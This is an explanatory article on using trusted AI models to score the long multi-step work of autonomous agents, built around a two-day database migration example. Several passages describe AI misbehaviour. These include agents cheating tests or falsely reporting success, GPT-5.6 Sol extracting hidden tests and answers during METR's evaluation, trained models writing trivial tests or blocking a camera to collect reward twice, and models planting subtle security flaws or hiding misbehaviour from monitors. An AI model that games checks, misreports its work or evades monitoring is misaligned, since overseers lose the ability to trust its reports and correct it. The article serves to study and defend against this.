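# Using trusted models to evaluate the long-horizon actions of autonomous AI systems

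## Long-running agents, slow human review and trusted models

An AI agent works on a task by taking actions itself, such as running commands, editing files, calling other programs and reading the results. Most agents today consist of a large language model and software that carries out its commands. An agent that works for hours or days takes more actions than people can check in time, and some of those actions help or cause harm only long afterwards. One response is to have a second AI model, the evaluator, score what the agent does. The evaluator is a trusted model if its users have stated grounds to believe that it will not deliberately give misleading scores. Users can use the scores to catch bad work or to train the agent.

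At the start of 2026, most stretches of unattended work were still short. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the median turn in Claude Code, the company's programming agent, lasted about 45 seconds. A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The 99.9th percentile nearly doubled between October 2025 and January 2026, from under 25 minutes to over 45. METR (2026), which measures what AI systems can do, estimated that the length of task models complete half the time has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, or roughly sevenfold a year. METR measures task length by the time a human would need, not by how long an agent runs. By November 2026, engineers had guides such as *Long-horizon agents and durable execution*, which covers agents for tasks that take days or weeks. Amazon repeats Anthropic's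 description of Claude Fable 5 as a model that can run for days, though a seller's description is weak evidence about ordinary use.

### A two-day database migration

Suppose a company has an agent move its customer database from an old system to a new one, a job that takes two days of continuous work. The standard terms for describing this job come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trial and numerical reward. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) gives the usual set-up. At each step the agent takes one action, such as running a script that copies the table of customers, and receives an observation, such as an error message about malformed dates. The agent's policy is the rule that turns all the actions and observations so far into probabilities for the next action. In a language-model agent,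 the network's weights determine the policy, and training changes the policy by changing the weights.

The trajectory is the full sequence of actions *a* and observations *o*, from the first command to the last:

τ = (a₁, o₁, a₂, o₂, …, a_T, o_T)

An agent that takes two actions a minute for two days produces a trajectory of T = 5,760 actions. The horizon is the number of steps, or the time, between an action and the results that matter. It can extend past the end of the trajectory. For example, if the agent picks the wrong date format at step 40, the company may not notice until it sends out its monthly bills three weeks after the agent has finished.

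A reward is a number that the training process attaches to a step, and the return is the sum of the rewards along the trajectory:

R = r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T

Some algorithms discount later rewards, giving them less weight in this sum. Training then makes the actions that led to a high return more likely.

The designers decide where the rewards come from. With an outcome reward, every step earns zero except the last, which earns 1 if the new database holds every customer and the company's applications run on it. With process rewards, each step gets its own score, such as a high one for taking a backup before altering a table or a low one for switching off a data check that keeps failing. These numbers could come from a person or from a reward model, which has learned from people's feedback to give rewards in their place.

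Any such score can fail to measure what the company wanted. Suppose the final test compares the number of customer records in the old and new databases, and 3,000 records fail to convert. The agent could delete those 3,000 from the old database. The counts would then match, and the agent would get an outcome reward of 1 even though the company had lost the data. Getting a high score through behaviour the designers did not want is called reward hacking. Process rewards can be hacked too, since an agent that earns points for backups can make many needless ones.

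### Too few judgements, and too late

A database engineer who watched the migration would probably object to the deletion, but watching every action takes a lot of time. At two minutes per action, reviewing this one trajectory takes 11,520 minutes, or 24 eight-hour working days for two days of the agent's work. A firm with 1,000 such agents would have 2,000 new actions to review every minute, which would keep 4,000 people busy at any given moment. Since the agents also work at night and at weekends, and a person works perhaps 40 hours a week, the firm would need to employ 16,800 reviewers.

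The limit here is throughput, because reviewers don't have time to judge enough of the actions. The actions themselves may be quite intelligible. An engineer with a free afternoon could work out exactly what any one conversion script in the trajectory does, but couldn't do this for all of them. In practice the firm sets a review budget per action, and this budget determines how subtle a fault can be before reviewers miss it. An engineering department could work out the effects of almost any single command in a migration if it studied only that command for a month, but one person with two minutes per command could miss the effects of many.

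Slow human review may be less of a problem in training than in use. If more capable models learn from fewer examples, developers can train them on a small number of very careful human judgements. In use, any one of the 5,760 steps could destroy data, and a firm that reviews a random 1% of them has a 99% chance of leaving a given destructive step unreviewed.

Latency is a separate problem, because a sound judgement can still arrive too late. Hiring more reviewers shortens the queue but not the two minutes that each reading takes. If the agent waits for approval before each action, every step takes two and a half minutes instead of half a minute, and the two-day migration takes ten days. Otherwise, the reviewer reads about a deletion after it has happened. Late judgements also make training worse. Many algorithms learn from the agent's recent behaviour, and by the time a label arrives, the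 weights may have changed so much that the label describes a policy no longer in use.

Some work is too hard for a reviewer to judge, however much time they have. The agent might write a new scheme for keeping two live databases consistent, with a flaw that nobody at the company can find. The reviewer only needs to know how good the agent's approach to the migration was, not which approach would be best. Scalable oversight means methods of giving correct feedback on work that people cannot judge unaided, or cannot judge in time. Discussions of it often focus on work beyond human understanding, but reviewers already run short of time with agents no cleverer than they are.

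Two minutes may also be an underestimate. Many commands make sense only as part of a plan, so the reviewer has to keep the plan in mind to judge them. For example, removing an index before a bulk copy is good practice, but failing to rebuild it afterwards is a serious fault. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes a reviewer who must judge each decision as an expert would, foresee side effects, and remember the agent's goal, current state and earlier actions, while the material arrives faster than anyone can read it.

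### Approval fatigue

The figure of 4,000 reviewers does not account for people reading the three-hundredth request less carefully than the first. When an agent keeps asking for permission, people stop paying close attention to what they approve, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue. A position paper by Mitchell and colleagues, which reviews other people's evidence and contains no new measurements, connects approval fatigue to an older finding about industrial automation. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation": the more a system does by itself, the more its operators lose the skill and awareness they need when it fails.

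Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a coding study for which the company hired 1,053 professional testers without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, a plainly dangerous command replaced the text of one ordinary permission prompt. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. An automated check, given the same commands, blocked 937, or 89%, including 800 that testers had approved. Testers blocked 6 that the check had allowed, and 110 got past both.

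Anthropic sells Claude Code and published these numbers to justify replacing most permission prompts with the automated check. The testers also worked in an environment set up for the study, where their mistakes had no real consequences, so an engineer guarding a real customer database might well do better than 13.6%. The artificial setting is less likely to explain the fall from 17% to 5%, because it was the same early and late, although testers who got through 50 prompts may have been hastier to begin with. Figures from ordinary use show a similar pattern. Users approve 97% of permission prompts, which would prove little by itself because most commands are harmless, but they reject 39% of plans when Claude presents a whole plan for approval. People evidently still exercise judgement when the question is large enough to justify the effort and does not come every half minute.

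If reviewers' attention runs down with use, asking them to review more actions can make oversight less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) illustrates this with two hypothetical automated guards that refer risky actions to a human. One guard's reviewer gets five requests and reads each carefully. The other's has approved about three hundred routine requests by the time a malicious action arrives, and approves that too. The safest referral rate is therefore below 100%. An attacker could also exploit this weakness. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that both Anthropic and the AI company Perplexity regard approval fatigue as a core vulnerability, and cites work at Google DeepMind that anticipates attacks designed to wear reviewers down.

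Many users no longer approve each step. In Anthropic's study of agent autonomy, new users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a sign of active monitoring, and it may be one, but the interruption rate is a poor measure of how many dangerous actions a user would catch. The most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), and another 17% of interruptions came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

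### What "trusted" means

An automated evaluator does not get tired, and in Anthropic's test the check's block rate stayed the same however long the session had lasted. But a company that hands its reviewing to a model needs a reason to trust it. A "trusted" model is one that its developers believe is not scheming, which would mean behaving as they wish while under observation and working against them when it expects to get away with it. A scheming evaluator could give a high score to the one harmful command. Developers usually trust a model for one of three reasons: it is too weak to scheme, tests support its good intentions, or its makers built it only to predict.

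The most conservative reason to trust a model is that it is too weak to sustain a deception. To test this, developers can write a quiz on how an AI with hidden aims ought to behave during training, or on the model's own situation (for instance, how much of its code people read before running it), then train the model on part of the quiz and test it on the rest. A model that still fails is very unlikely to be capable of sustained deception. The argument is weaker if the model can plan at length in a form that nobody reads, because it may then manage in many small steps what it cannot do in one. Deception is also harder to rule out in more capable models, so the models that qualify as trusted on this basis tend to be weaker than the agents they are supposed to judge.

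A stronger model could in principle qualify as trusted by passing tests of its intentions. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, lists auditing models for "concerning propensities" before deployment as one of the main tasks of AI oversight. Such an audit has to allow for models that can recognize it and behave better during it, and how far any test can establish trust is a separate question.

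The third ground for trusting a model is how it was trained. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a model that only estimates how probable a statement is, given a fixed body of data. Most of the text in that data is recorded as a claim someone made, so the model treats a goal expressed there as evidence about the speaker and does not adopt it. Training never rewards the predictor for what happens after people act on its answers, so it has no reason to steer events. Using this property and the assumption that dangerous predictors are rare among all possible ones, the paper proves a bound on the chance that training produces a dangerous one. *AI Safety* (2026) describes how such a predictor would guard an agent by estimating the likely benefits, the likely harms and the uncertainty before a consequential action. So far this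 is an argument for a design. Much depends on the step that separates claims from facts, which has a list of requirements but no finished algorithm.

None of the three grounds guarantees that an evaluator's scores are correct. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this about their own proposal. "Honesty" in their sense allows for errors caused by poor data, a bad starting assumption or too little computing power, and their safety argument does not cover harm from honest mistakes. An honest but weak model might read the date-conversion script, fail to notice that it ignores time zones, and score it 0.9. A very accurate evaluator could also be dishonest, scoring 5,759 steps correctly and lying about one. If an engineer re-examines a random 100 scores from an honest evaluator, the error rate in that sample is a fair guide to its error rate on similar steps. The sample is no guide if the evaluator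 is dishonest, because such a model can choose where to be wrong. The 89% in Anthropic's test likewise measures accuracy on one kind of planted command, and does not establish whether the check is honest.

### The score as a check and as a reward

Anthropic's automated check uses a model to classify each command that Claude Code proposes and block those that seem irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. The agent then tries another approach or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval. A check can also refer doubtful cases to people. If a trusted model refers 1% of actions, the firm with 1,000 agents has 20 a minute to review and needs 40 reviewers at a time instead of 4,000. All other actions go ahead without a human reading them, so this approach depends heavily on the model's accuracy.

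The same score can instead serve as a reward in training. It then counts toward the return, and the algorithm adjusts the agent's weights to make high-scoring actions more likely. An evaluator that misses time zone errors would, as a check, let through any faulty conversions the agent happens to write, but if its score is the reward, each faulty conversion it scores highly makes the agent more likely to write another.

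A company can move from one use to the other without fully intending to. Mitchell and colleagues point out that developers may treat users' approvals as evidence of success when they train the agent further. Tired users approve quickly, especially when a summary is fluent and confident, so the agent would learn to produce confident summaries and easily skimmed plans, which make scrutiny even less likely. Mitchell and colleagues describe this loop as a possibility and do not measure it, but each step is plausible.

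### Early proposals

The idea of training an agent on someone's opinion of its actions is older than the agents described here. In 2014 Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed "approval-directed agents", which would have no goal of their own and would always take the action that an overseer would rate most highly after long reflection. Two years later Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which used the example of a cleaning robot to set out five research problems. These included reward hacking and scalable oversight, the problem of training an agent properly when the true measure of success is impractical to apply often. In 2018 Leike and colleagues made reward modelling into a general programme, in which a model learns a reward function from the user's feedback and reinforcement learning then trains the agent on it. They also suggested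 that agents trained in this way could help the user evaluate the next agent, which they called recursive reward modelling. The user has only to evaluate outcomes, and need not comment on every action or work out which ones led to success. This assumes, as they acknowledge, that for many tasks it is easier to evaluate an outcome than to produce the right behaviour. The assumption holds well for a game of Go, where the result is clear as soon as the game ends, but the company with the new database may have to wait for its monthly bills before it can evaluate the outcome.

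## Why the results of long sequences of actions are hard to assess

After the monthly bills go out, the company with the new database still has to work out what they imply about 5,760 separate actions. Waiting for results is the simplest of seven difficulties, and several of the others would remain even if the bills went out the same evening.

### Delay

A score is useful only if it is available before someone has to act on it. The company must decide the morning after the migration whether to switch its applications to the new database. A developer training the agent wants a reward within hours, before the next change to the weights. Neither can wait for the bills, so both use a measure available that day, such as the count of customer records. The agent may then learn to do well on that measure rather than to migrate the data correctly.

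Sometimes the result could be so harmful that nobody would want to wait for it. In a 2024 talk, *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Jan Leike gave the example of assessing whether an agent's long trajectory harmed a human. He pointed out that one could find out by running the agent and seeing what happens, but that this is no way to test it. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar argument about agents that do safety research. Most sciences correct their mistakes by trying again, but if an agent wrongly concludes that a new model is safe, people may find the mistake only after they have deployed the model, when it could already have done serious harm.

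### One result, thousands of steps

A correct set of bills is a single result for the whole trajectory, and it depends partly on luck. The same agent can succeed at a task on one attempt and fail on the next. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent built on GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An agent will therefore often fail after making a good decision or succeed after making a bad one.

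Suppose that at step 40 the agent can inspect a sample of the old dates before it chooses a format, and that this raises the chance of a successful migration from 50% to 52%. To detect the improvement, the company could run many migrations, require the inspection in a random half of them, and compare the two success rates. With *n* trajectories in each group, the difference between the rates has a standard error of about √(0.5/*n*). For *n* = 100 that is 7 percentage points, far more than the 2-point improvement.

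Researchers commonly ask that a test raise a false alarm only 5% of the time when there is no effect (the 5% level), and that it detect a real effect 80% of the time (80% power). To meet both conditions, the true difference has to be about 2.8 standard errors, 1.96 for the first and 0.84 for the second. This gives

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.52 × 0.48) / (0.52 − 0.50)² ≈ 9,800

trajectories in each group. Together the two groups need 19,600 two-day migrations. A firm that put 1,000 agents on nothing else would finish in 39 days, and would then know the value of one decision.

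Big effects take far fewer trajectories to detect. If the inspection raised success from 50% to 60%, fewer than 400 trajectories per group would be enough. But halving the effect roughly quadruples the number required, and most single decisions in a long job probably make little difference. Even if none of the 5,760 decisions mattered, testing them all at the 5% level would produce about 288 false positives.

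Given only an outcome reward, a simple training algorithm strengthens every action in a successful trajectory, including the bad ones, instead of testing each decision separately. It relies on the errors to average out over many runs. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long-running agents, concludes that a single reward or pass-or-fail check becomes less informative as tasks get longer. Researchers have mostly responded by scoring individual steps. One person classified the papers, largely with keyword rules, so the survey is better evidence of what researchers worry about than of how quickly rewards and checks become less informative.

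### The unseen alternative

The experiment above works because the company decides at random which agents inspect the dates. In ordinary use, the agent decides based on what has already happened. For example, an agent might make extra backups after many errors. Failed migrations would then contain more backups than successful ones, and an analyst who only had the logs could conclude that backups cause failure. To learn what effect a backup had on a particular migration, the analyst would need to see the same migration without the backup, which never took place.

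The effect of a choice is easier to assess for software agents than in most of life, because an engineer can save a copy of the whole system at step 40 and restart from there with a different choice. Chance still affects the restarted runs, so the engineer needs many of them. The copy also covers only what is inside the company's computers. If the agent emailed a supplier at step 35 and the supplier changed a delivery, restoring a saved copy would not undo that change.

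The difficulty of assessing a long sequence of actions is easy to overlook when the task succeeds. A two-day migration that works gets an outcome reward of 1, even if another method would have worked in three hours. The reward measures how the job turned out, which can be quite different from how much the agent's choices improved the outcome.

### Acceptable steps, unacceptable whole

Suppose again that 3,000 customer records fail to convert. At step 1,000, the agent moves them to a separate table so that they don't hold up the rest, which is good practice. At step 3,000, it writes a script that deletes temporary tables when the job is over, which is routine cleanup. At step 5,700, it compares the number of records in the main tables of the two databases. The numbers match, the script runs, and the 3,000 records are deleted. An engineer who reviewed each step alone could reasonably approve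 all three.

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) defines multi-step reward hacking as a case where an agent gets a high return by following an undesired strategy over several steps, and that return requires at least two of the steps, none of which is enough on its own. A reviewer who looks for one bad action may not find one. In his talk, Leike described a more hostile version, in which a model plants small security flaws, each too subtle to catch, and exploits them once it has enough.

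Combining evidence can also lead to overconfidence. Suppose the agent runs five different checks on the new database, each with a 10% chance of missing lost records. If the checks fail independently, the chance that all five miss the loss is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. If all five use the same faulty list of customers, the chance is closer to 1 in 10. Even if the error rate reported for each check is accurate, the company would be far too confident if it multiplied the rates together. Bowkis and colleagues consider this a central danger in automated safety research, because agents with the same weights and training data are likely to share assumptions. They also doubt that current methods of scalable oversight handle it well.

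### Evidence from the agent itself

In the last example, the agent chose the checks. Agents often write the tests for their own code and the summary that a busy reviewer reads first. A long trajectory gives them more chances to influence how others judge the later steps.

In a small experiment, Farquhar and colleagues trained a language model to write test cases for a programming problem and then code to solve it. The model earned one reward if the tests were correct, whether or not they covered the problem properly, and another for code that passed them. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, it learned to write correct but trivial tests, such as a set in which every case had the same answer. Its measured reward went up, but its code did badly on a separate set of good tests. In a second experiment, a simple simulated agent learned to block the camera that recorded its work so that it could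 collect the same reward twice. The researchers designed both settings so that cheating would be possible, and the programming task had only two steps. The experiments show that training can produce this behaviour, but not how common it is.

Weak evidence is common even without such a training set-up. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined the tests that coding agents included with changes meant to speed up existing software. It found that in most of the accepted changes, the tests also passed on the old, slow code, so passing them did not show that the change had helped. The agents may not have intended this, since people also write uninformative tests. *Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) studied 411 records of coding agents at work and found that long logs and confident summaries often hid what a change had left out. Larger reviewing models were not consistently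 better at finding these omissions.

Agents' reports of their own work are sometimes false. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' own evaluations on coding tasks that were impossible to complete. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests in 45% of attempts, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29%. These rates don't apply to ordinary work, because failure was the only honest result on these tasks, but an agent on a long job will sometimes reach a point where it cannot do what the user asked.

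### Eleven hours or 270

METR's evaluation of an OpenAI model in June 2026 is a good example of how far a verdict can depend on the way cheating counts. METR was estimating the model's time horizon, which measures the difficulty of the tasks an agent can do. It gives the agent more than a hundred software tasks, chosen because a program can check the answers, and times skilled people on most of the same tasks. It then fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the time *t* that a person needs:

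P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here *h* is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic agent software. METR defined cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task ruled out. In one task, Sol's intermediate submissions contained code designed to reveal the hidden tests. In another, Sol extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

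METR estimated Sol's time horizon in three ways from the same agent behavior, changing only how it treated the attempts that involved cheating. Counting them as failures, as METR normally does, gave 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. Counting them as successes gave over 270 hours. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, but removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate.

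The formula helps explain why the estimates are so far apart. Suppose that reclassifying the cheating raises the success rate on 11.3-hour tasks from 50% to 80%, and that β stays the same. The horizon then becomes 45 hours if β is 1, and 181 hours if β is 0.5. When success declines slowly with task length, a modest change in the scores changes the horizon greatly. Other assumptions matter less. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a large systematic error in the human times would change a model's horizon by a factor of 2.3, compared with more than 20 for the treatment of Sol's cheating.

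Neither extreme is obviously right. A customer who wants an honest solution should count cheating as failure. Someone who wants to know what the model is capable of might find 11.3 hours too low, because a model that took a shortcut may also have been able to solve the task properly. METR considered none of the three figures robust, and it regards all measurements above 16 hours on that set of tasks as unreliable. It concluded from other benchmark results and the long-term trend that Sol was not far ahead of contemporary models.

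Newer models seem to cheat less. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol in a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. METR had warned in June that a sharp fall in visible misbehaviour could also mean that models had learned to avoid detection. If so, scores would become less reliable while appearing more reliable.

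### Move 37

In 2016, Google DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played a match against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. Its 37th move in the second game looked like a blunder to experts, but after the game they recognized it as brilliant. Someone approving AlphaGo's moves one at a time would probably have rejected it.

Farquhar and colleagues use AlphaGo's move 37 to argue that people cannot judge an action by whether it surprises them. In Go the rules define winning exactly, so a strange move that wins is a good move. Outside games the score may be wrong. When an agent takes an action nobody understands, it may have found something better than people know how to do, or it may have reached a situation the score's designers never considered, where a high score means little. People can't always tell which has happened, or notice that they need to check.

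In the migration, the agent might skip the database's import command and write the files directly in the new system's on-disk format, finishing ten times faster. An expert might admire this, but the import command also rejects malformed records, and the speed might come from skipping that check. An evaluator will reject real improvements if it marks down everything unfamiliar, but trusting the final result will lead it to accept some bad methods that happen to score well.

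### Tasks with no agreed result

All of this assumes that people could recognize success if they saw it soon and clearly enough. Bowkis and colleagues call a task crisp if someone can verify success and experts reliably agree on the answer, as with a mathematical proof. A fuzzy task, such as deciding what a research paper implies, has no clear criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree.

Some fuzzy tasks are easy to judge, such as whether a photograph contains a bus, although few people could write down the rule they use. On harder tasks, if reviewers differ only at random, a company can ask ten of them and take the average. Averaging doesn't help when most experts make the same mistake. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible medium called the aether, and a panel of ten of them would have endorsed it. Physicists abandoned the idea only after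 an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905.

Models are still weaker on this kind of work. METR included some in its November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The second task directly tests models as evaluators, though philosophy is an extreme case with little commercial demand.

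### Test-passing work that experts reject

Several studies of agents' programming have found that test results differ a good deal from expert opinion of the same work, even though programming seems the easiest agent work to assess because a computer can run the tests. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects and passed the maintainers' own tests 38% of the time. METR's staff read 15 of its submissions in full, including four that had passed, and found none fit to use as they were. The four needed an estimated 26 minutes of further work each, mostly on missing tests, documentation and style. The sample is tiny, and both projects have unusually high standards.

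In a larger study from March 2026, METR (2026) had four maintainers of three well-known Python projects review 296 AI-written changes, nearly all of which had passed the automated tests. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each change. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, and accepted only 68% of them. Even after METR adjusted for this inconsistency, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI changes that passed the tests. Some rejections were about style, but others were for code that broke something else or failed to fix the problem.

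These figures are lower bounds on what agents can do. Each agent had one attempt and, unlike a human contributor, could not respond to comments. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is now more than a year old. The 68% figure will probably stay relevant for longer. Experienced maintainers rejected nearly a third of the work that their own projects had once accepted, which suggests that part of the disagreement between tests and experts is disagreement among experts.

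A security patch can block the attack used in the test without fixing the underlying weakness. *SecProbe* (2026) had two judges rate agents' patches for 353 security flaws, and an expert then reviewed the 41 cases on which the judges differed most. Of 100 patches that had passed the tests, the expert found 8 incomplete. The true number could be higher, because the expert saw only disputed cases.

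Tests can also fail good work. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of SWE-Bench Pro, a set of 731 programming tasks that the company had earlier recommended, and estimates that about 30% of them were broken. Some tests required details missing from the instructions, and others were so loose that incomplete work could pass. The best models had passed 80.3% of the tasks. Even if they solved every sound task, the broken tasks they passed must have made up at least a tenth of the benchmark. Software agents helped with the audit and found 200 broken tasks, while teams of five engineers found 249. The engineers were more than twice as likely as the agents to name loose tests as the main fault.

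Errors in the scoring matter most to anyone who needs high reliability. A 50% time horizon is little use to a company that must not lose its customer database. METR (2026) estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly varied tasks of each length, with faulty scores on far fewer than 1% of them. If 2% of the tasks were impossible to pass, a perfect agent would succeed 98% of the time and its measured 99% horizon would be zero.

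### What a faster evaluator changes

A model that scores each action in a second removes most of the wait for review, which can be long. The thousand or so runs METR uses to measure one time horizon should take about a day, but repairs, reruns and human checks for cheating extend the process to at least one or two weeks. A fast evaluator can also read all 5,760 actions of the migration instead of a sample. If it is capable enough, it might then notice the combined effect of the separate table at step 1,000 and the deletion script at step 3,000.

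Reading faster helps little with the other difficulties. It doesn't show what a different action would have led to, make a trivial test informative, or settle whether a strange method is ingenious or careless. The bills still go out three weeks later, and the 19,600 trial migrations still take 39,200 days of agents' time, however quickly someone scores them. With GPT-5.6 Sol, METR had already found the cheating that accounted for the difference between estimates of 11 and 270 hours, and reading faster would not have helped it decide which estimate to believe.

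## Scoring a whole trajectory with a trusted model

The most direct way to use a trusted model is to give it the record of the job after the agent has finished and ask how well the agent did. Companies that develop frontier AI already do something similar with the agents they use internally, according to *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, a paper from the AI policy research institute GovAI. A model reads transcripts of the agents' work afterward and flags suspicious activity, then people examine what it flagged and decide how to respond. A verdict at the end comes too late to stop a deletion, but it can be based on all 5,760 steps of the database migration.

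### What the evaluator receives

To judge the migration, the evaluator needs the task in the company's own words and the limits the company set, such as never deleting anything from the old database. It also needs the log of actions and observations and some view of the final state, such as a read-only copy of both databases.

Leaving one of these out changes the question the evaluator answers. *AJ-Bench* (2026), a test of models as evaluators, includes a simple prompt for judging a trajectory in a single reading. The evaluator gets the user's instruction and the trajectory, looks for errors, explains its reasoning, and ends with "true" if the agent completed the instruction or "false" if it did not. Suppose the agent emailed part of the customer list to an outside contractor to ask about the date formats, and then migrated everything correctly. An evaluator with this prompt could reasonably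 answer "true", because it was never told that customer data must stay inside the company.

The log may also be incomplete, especially when an agent hands parts of the job to other agents. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) examines a run in which an agent did machine-learning research and wrote a paper about it. The main agent started helper agents, which generated 89% of the run's almost 13 million tokens (the short pieces of text that language models read and write). An evaluator with only the main agent's log would have missed most of the work.

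### Logs too long for one reading

If each action in the migration and its output take 500 tokens, the log comes to 2.9 million tokens. That may be more than the evaluator can read at once, and models sometimes overlook details in a very long text even when it fits.

One solution is to shorten the log by fixed rules. *Lightweight, Rubric-Guided Trajectory Evaluation for Production AI Agents* (2026) describes a system that shortens each log to under a set number of characters. It removes outputs that repeat earlier ones and cuts long outputs down to the parts that seem relevant to a failure. It keeps the task, the order of the steps, and each step's input, type and status. If the migration printed the same warning about malformed dates 3,000 times, the evaluator would see it once. But the rules could also remove a line that looks routine and matters a great deal, like the one at step 5,700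 reporting that the two databases hold the same number of records.

If a log is short enough, the evaluator can be given all of it at once. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026) tests computer-use agents on tasks with hundreds of steps and tens of subgoals. For each step, the evaluator identifies which subgoals the agent was working on and judges whether they were feasible at that point and whether the agent made progress on them or completed them. After trying many arrangements, the designers chose to send the entire trajectory in a single request. This keeps the earlier steps available to the evaluator, which matters because whether a step makes sense often depends on what happened long before it.

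A trusted model has to read longer logs in pieces. In METR's *MALT* (2025), a collection of agent transcripts with labels for bad behaviour, the evaluator reads one piece at a time. Each piece begins with the first five messages of the transcript, as a reminder of the task. The evaluator gives a score from 0 to 10 and a reason for it.

Split into pieces of 100,000 tokens, the migration log would take 29 readings, each covering about 200 actions. The separate table for the 3,000 faulty records falls in the fifth piece, the deletion script in the fifteenth and the matching counts in the last, so no piece contains a fault by itself. Splitting the log can also increase false alarms. If the evaluator wrongly flags 1% of harmless pieces, its errors are independent, and one flagged piece is enough to flag the job, it will flag 1 − 0.99²⁹, or about 25%, of harmless migrations of this length.

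Layered summaries are meant to reconnect the pieces. A model summarises each piece, and the evaluator reads the 29 summaries together. The evaluator can then discover the loss of the 3,000 records, but only if the fifth summary mentions the separate table. That summary might leave the table out, because nothing had yet shown that it was important. It would help to keep a running list of unresolved items, such as records set aside or checks switched off, and to include in each summary a reference to the steps it covers, so that the evaluator or a person can reread them.

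Pilditch and colleagues, most of whom work at UK AISI, built their software around such references. A model read each of the main agent's 580 outputs, along with up to three outputs on either side, and gave it a label from a fixed list, such as debugging or writing up. The software then merged neighbouring outputs with the same label into phases on a timeline and linked each label to its source. The timeline made it easy to see what was missing. For example, only two outputs were labelled as forming hypotheses, which a reader of the finished paper might never have guessed. But each output could have only one label, so hypotheses that the agent formed in passing would not show up, and Pilditch and colleagues treat a missing label as weak evidence that the behaviour was absent.

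### Checking claims against evidence

An evaluator has to distinguish the agent's claims from the observations in the log. For example, "All customers migrated successfully" is a claim if the agent wrote it, while a customer count returned by the database is an observation. The evaluator can list the claims in the agent's final report, look for an observation that supports each one, and mark the claims that have no support. Sometimes the log contains no suitable observation because the agent never made the check.

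*A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) separates passive judges, which work only from the text they receive and what they already know, from evaluators that plan their own checks, use tools and gather evidence before they decide. For the migration, such an evaluator could take a backup of the old database made before the job and look up each of its customer numbers in the new one. This check would find the 3,000 missing records even if the evaluator had misunderstood every script in the log. It would miss appointments in the wrong time zone unless the evaluator also thought to compare the dates.

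Pilditch and colleagues ran this kind of check on the agent's research paper by looking up its references in public registries of publications. They confirmed 20 of the 46 references, found a matching title for another 8, and could not confirm 18. For a human-written paper on the same question, they could not confirm 4 of 69. A reference missing from the registries may still be real, but a reviewer can use the comparison to decide where to look, and it doesn't depend on how confident the paper sounds.

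Evaluators that run their own checks do not always do better. The survey compared published scores, with new runs to fill the gaps, and found uneven gains, perhaps because a tool helps most when the answer can be looked up in a database and least when the question is whether a design was sensible. The checks also take time and need access to the system. An evaluator that can run commands on a live database could damage it, so it is safer to give it a copy.

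### From a rubric to a verdict

A rubric is a written set of criteria with instructions for applying them. The research lab Transluce wrote several to measure how often coding agents misbehave in ordinary use. Its researchers gave Claude Fable a plain description of each behaviour, transcripts that contained it, and examples of finished rubrics for other behaviours. Claude Fable drafted a definition, a procedure for deciding whether the behaviour was present, worked examples, and an answer form with boxes for "tough call" and "severe". According to *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, the researchers edited the drafts by hand, ran them on 100 random sessions, read cases marked severe, and rewrote the rubrics. After several rounds, they had GPT-5.6 Sol give severe cases a sceptical second reading.

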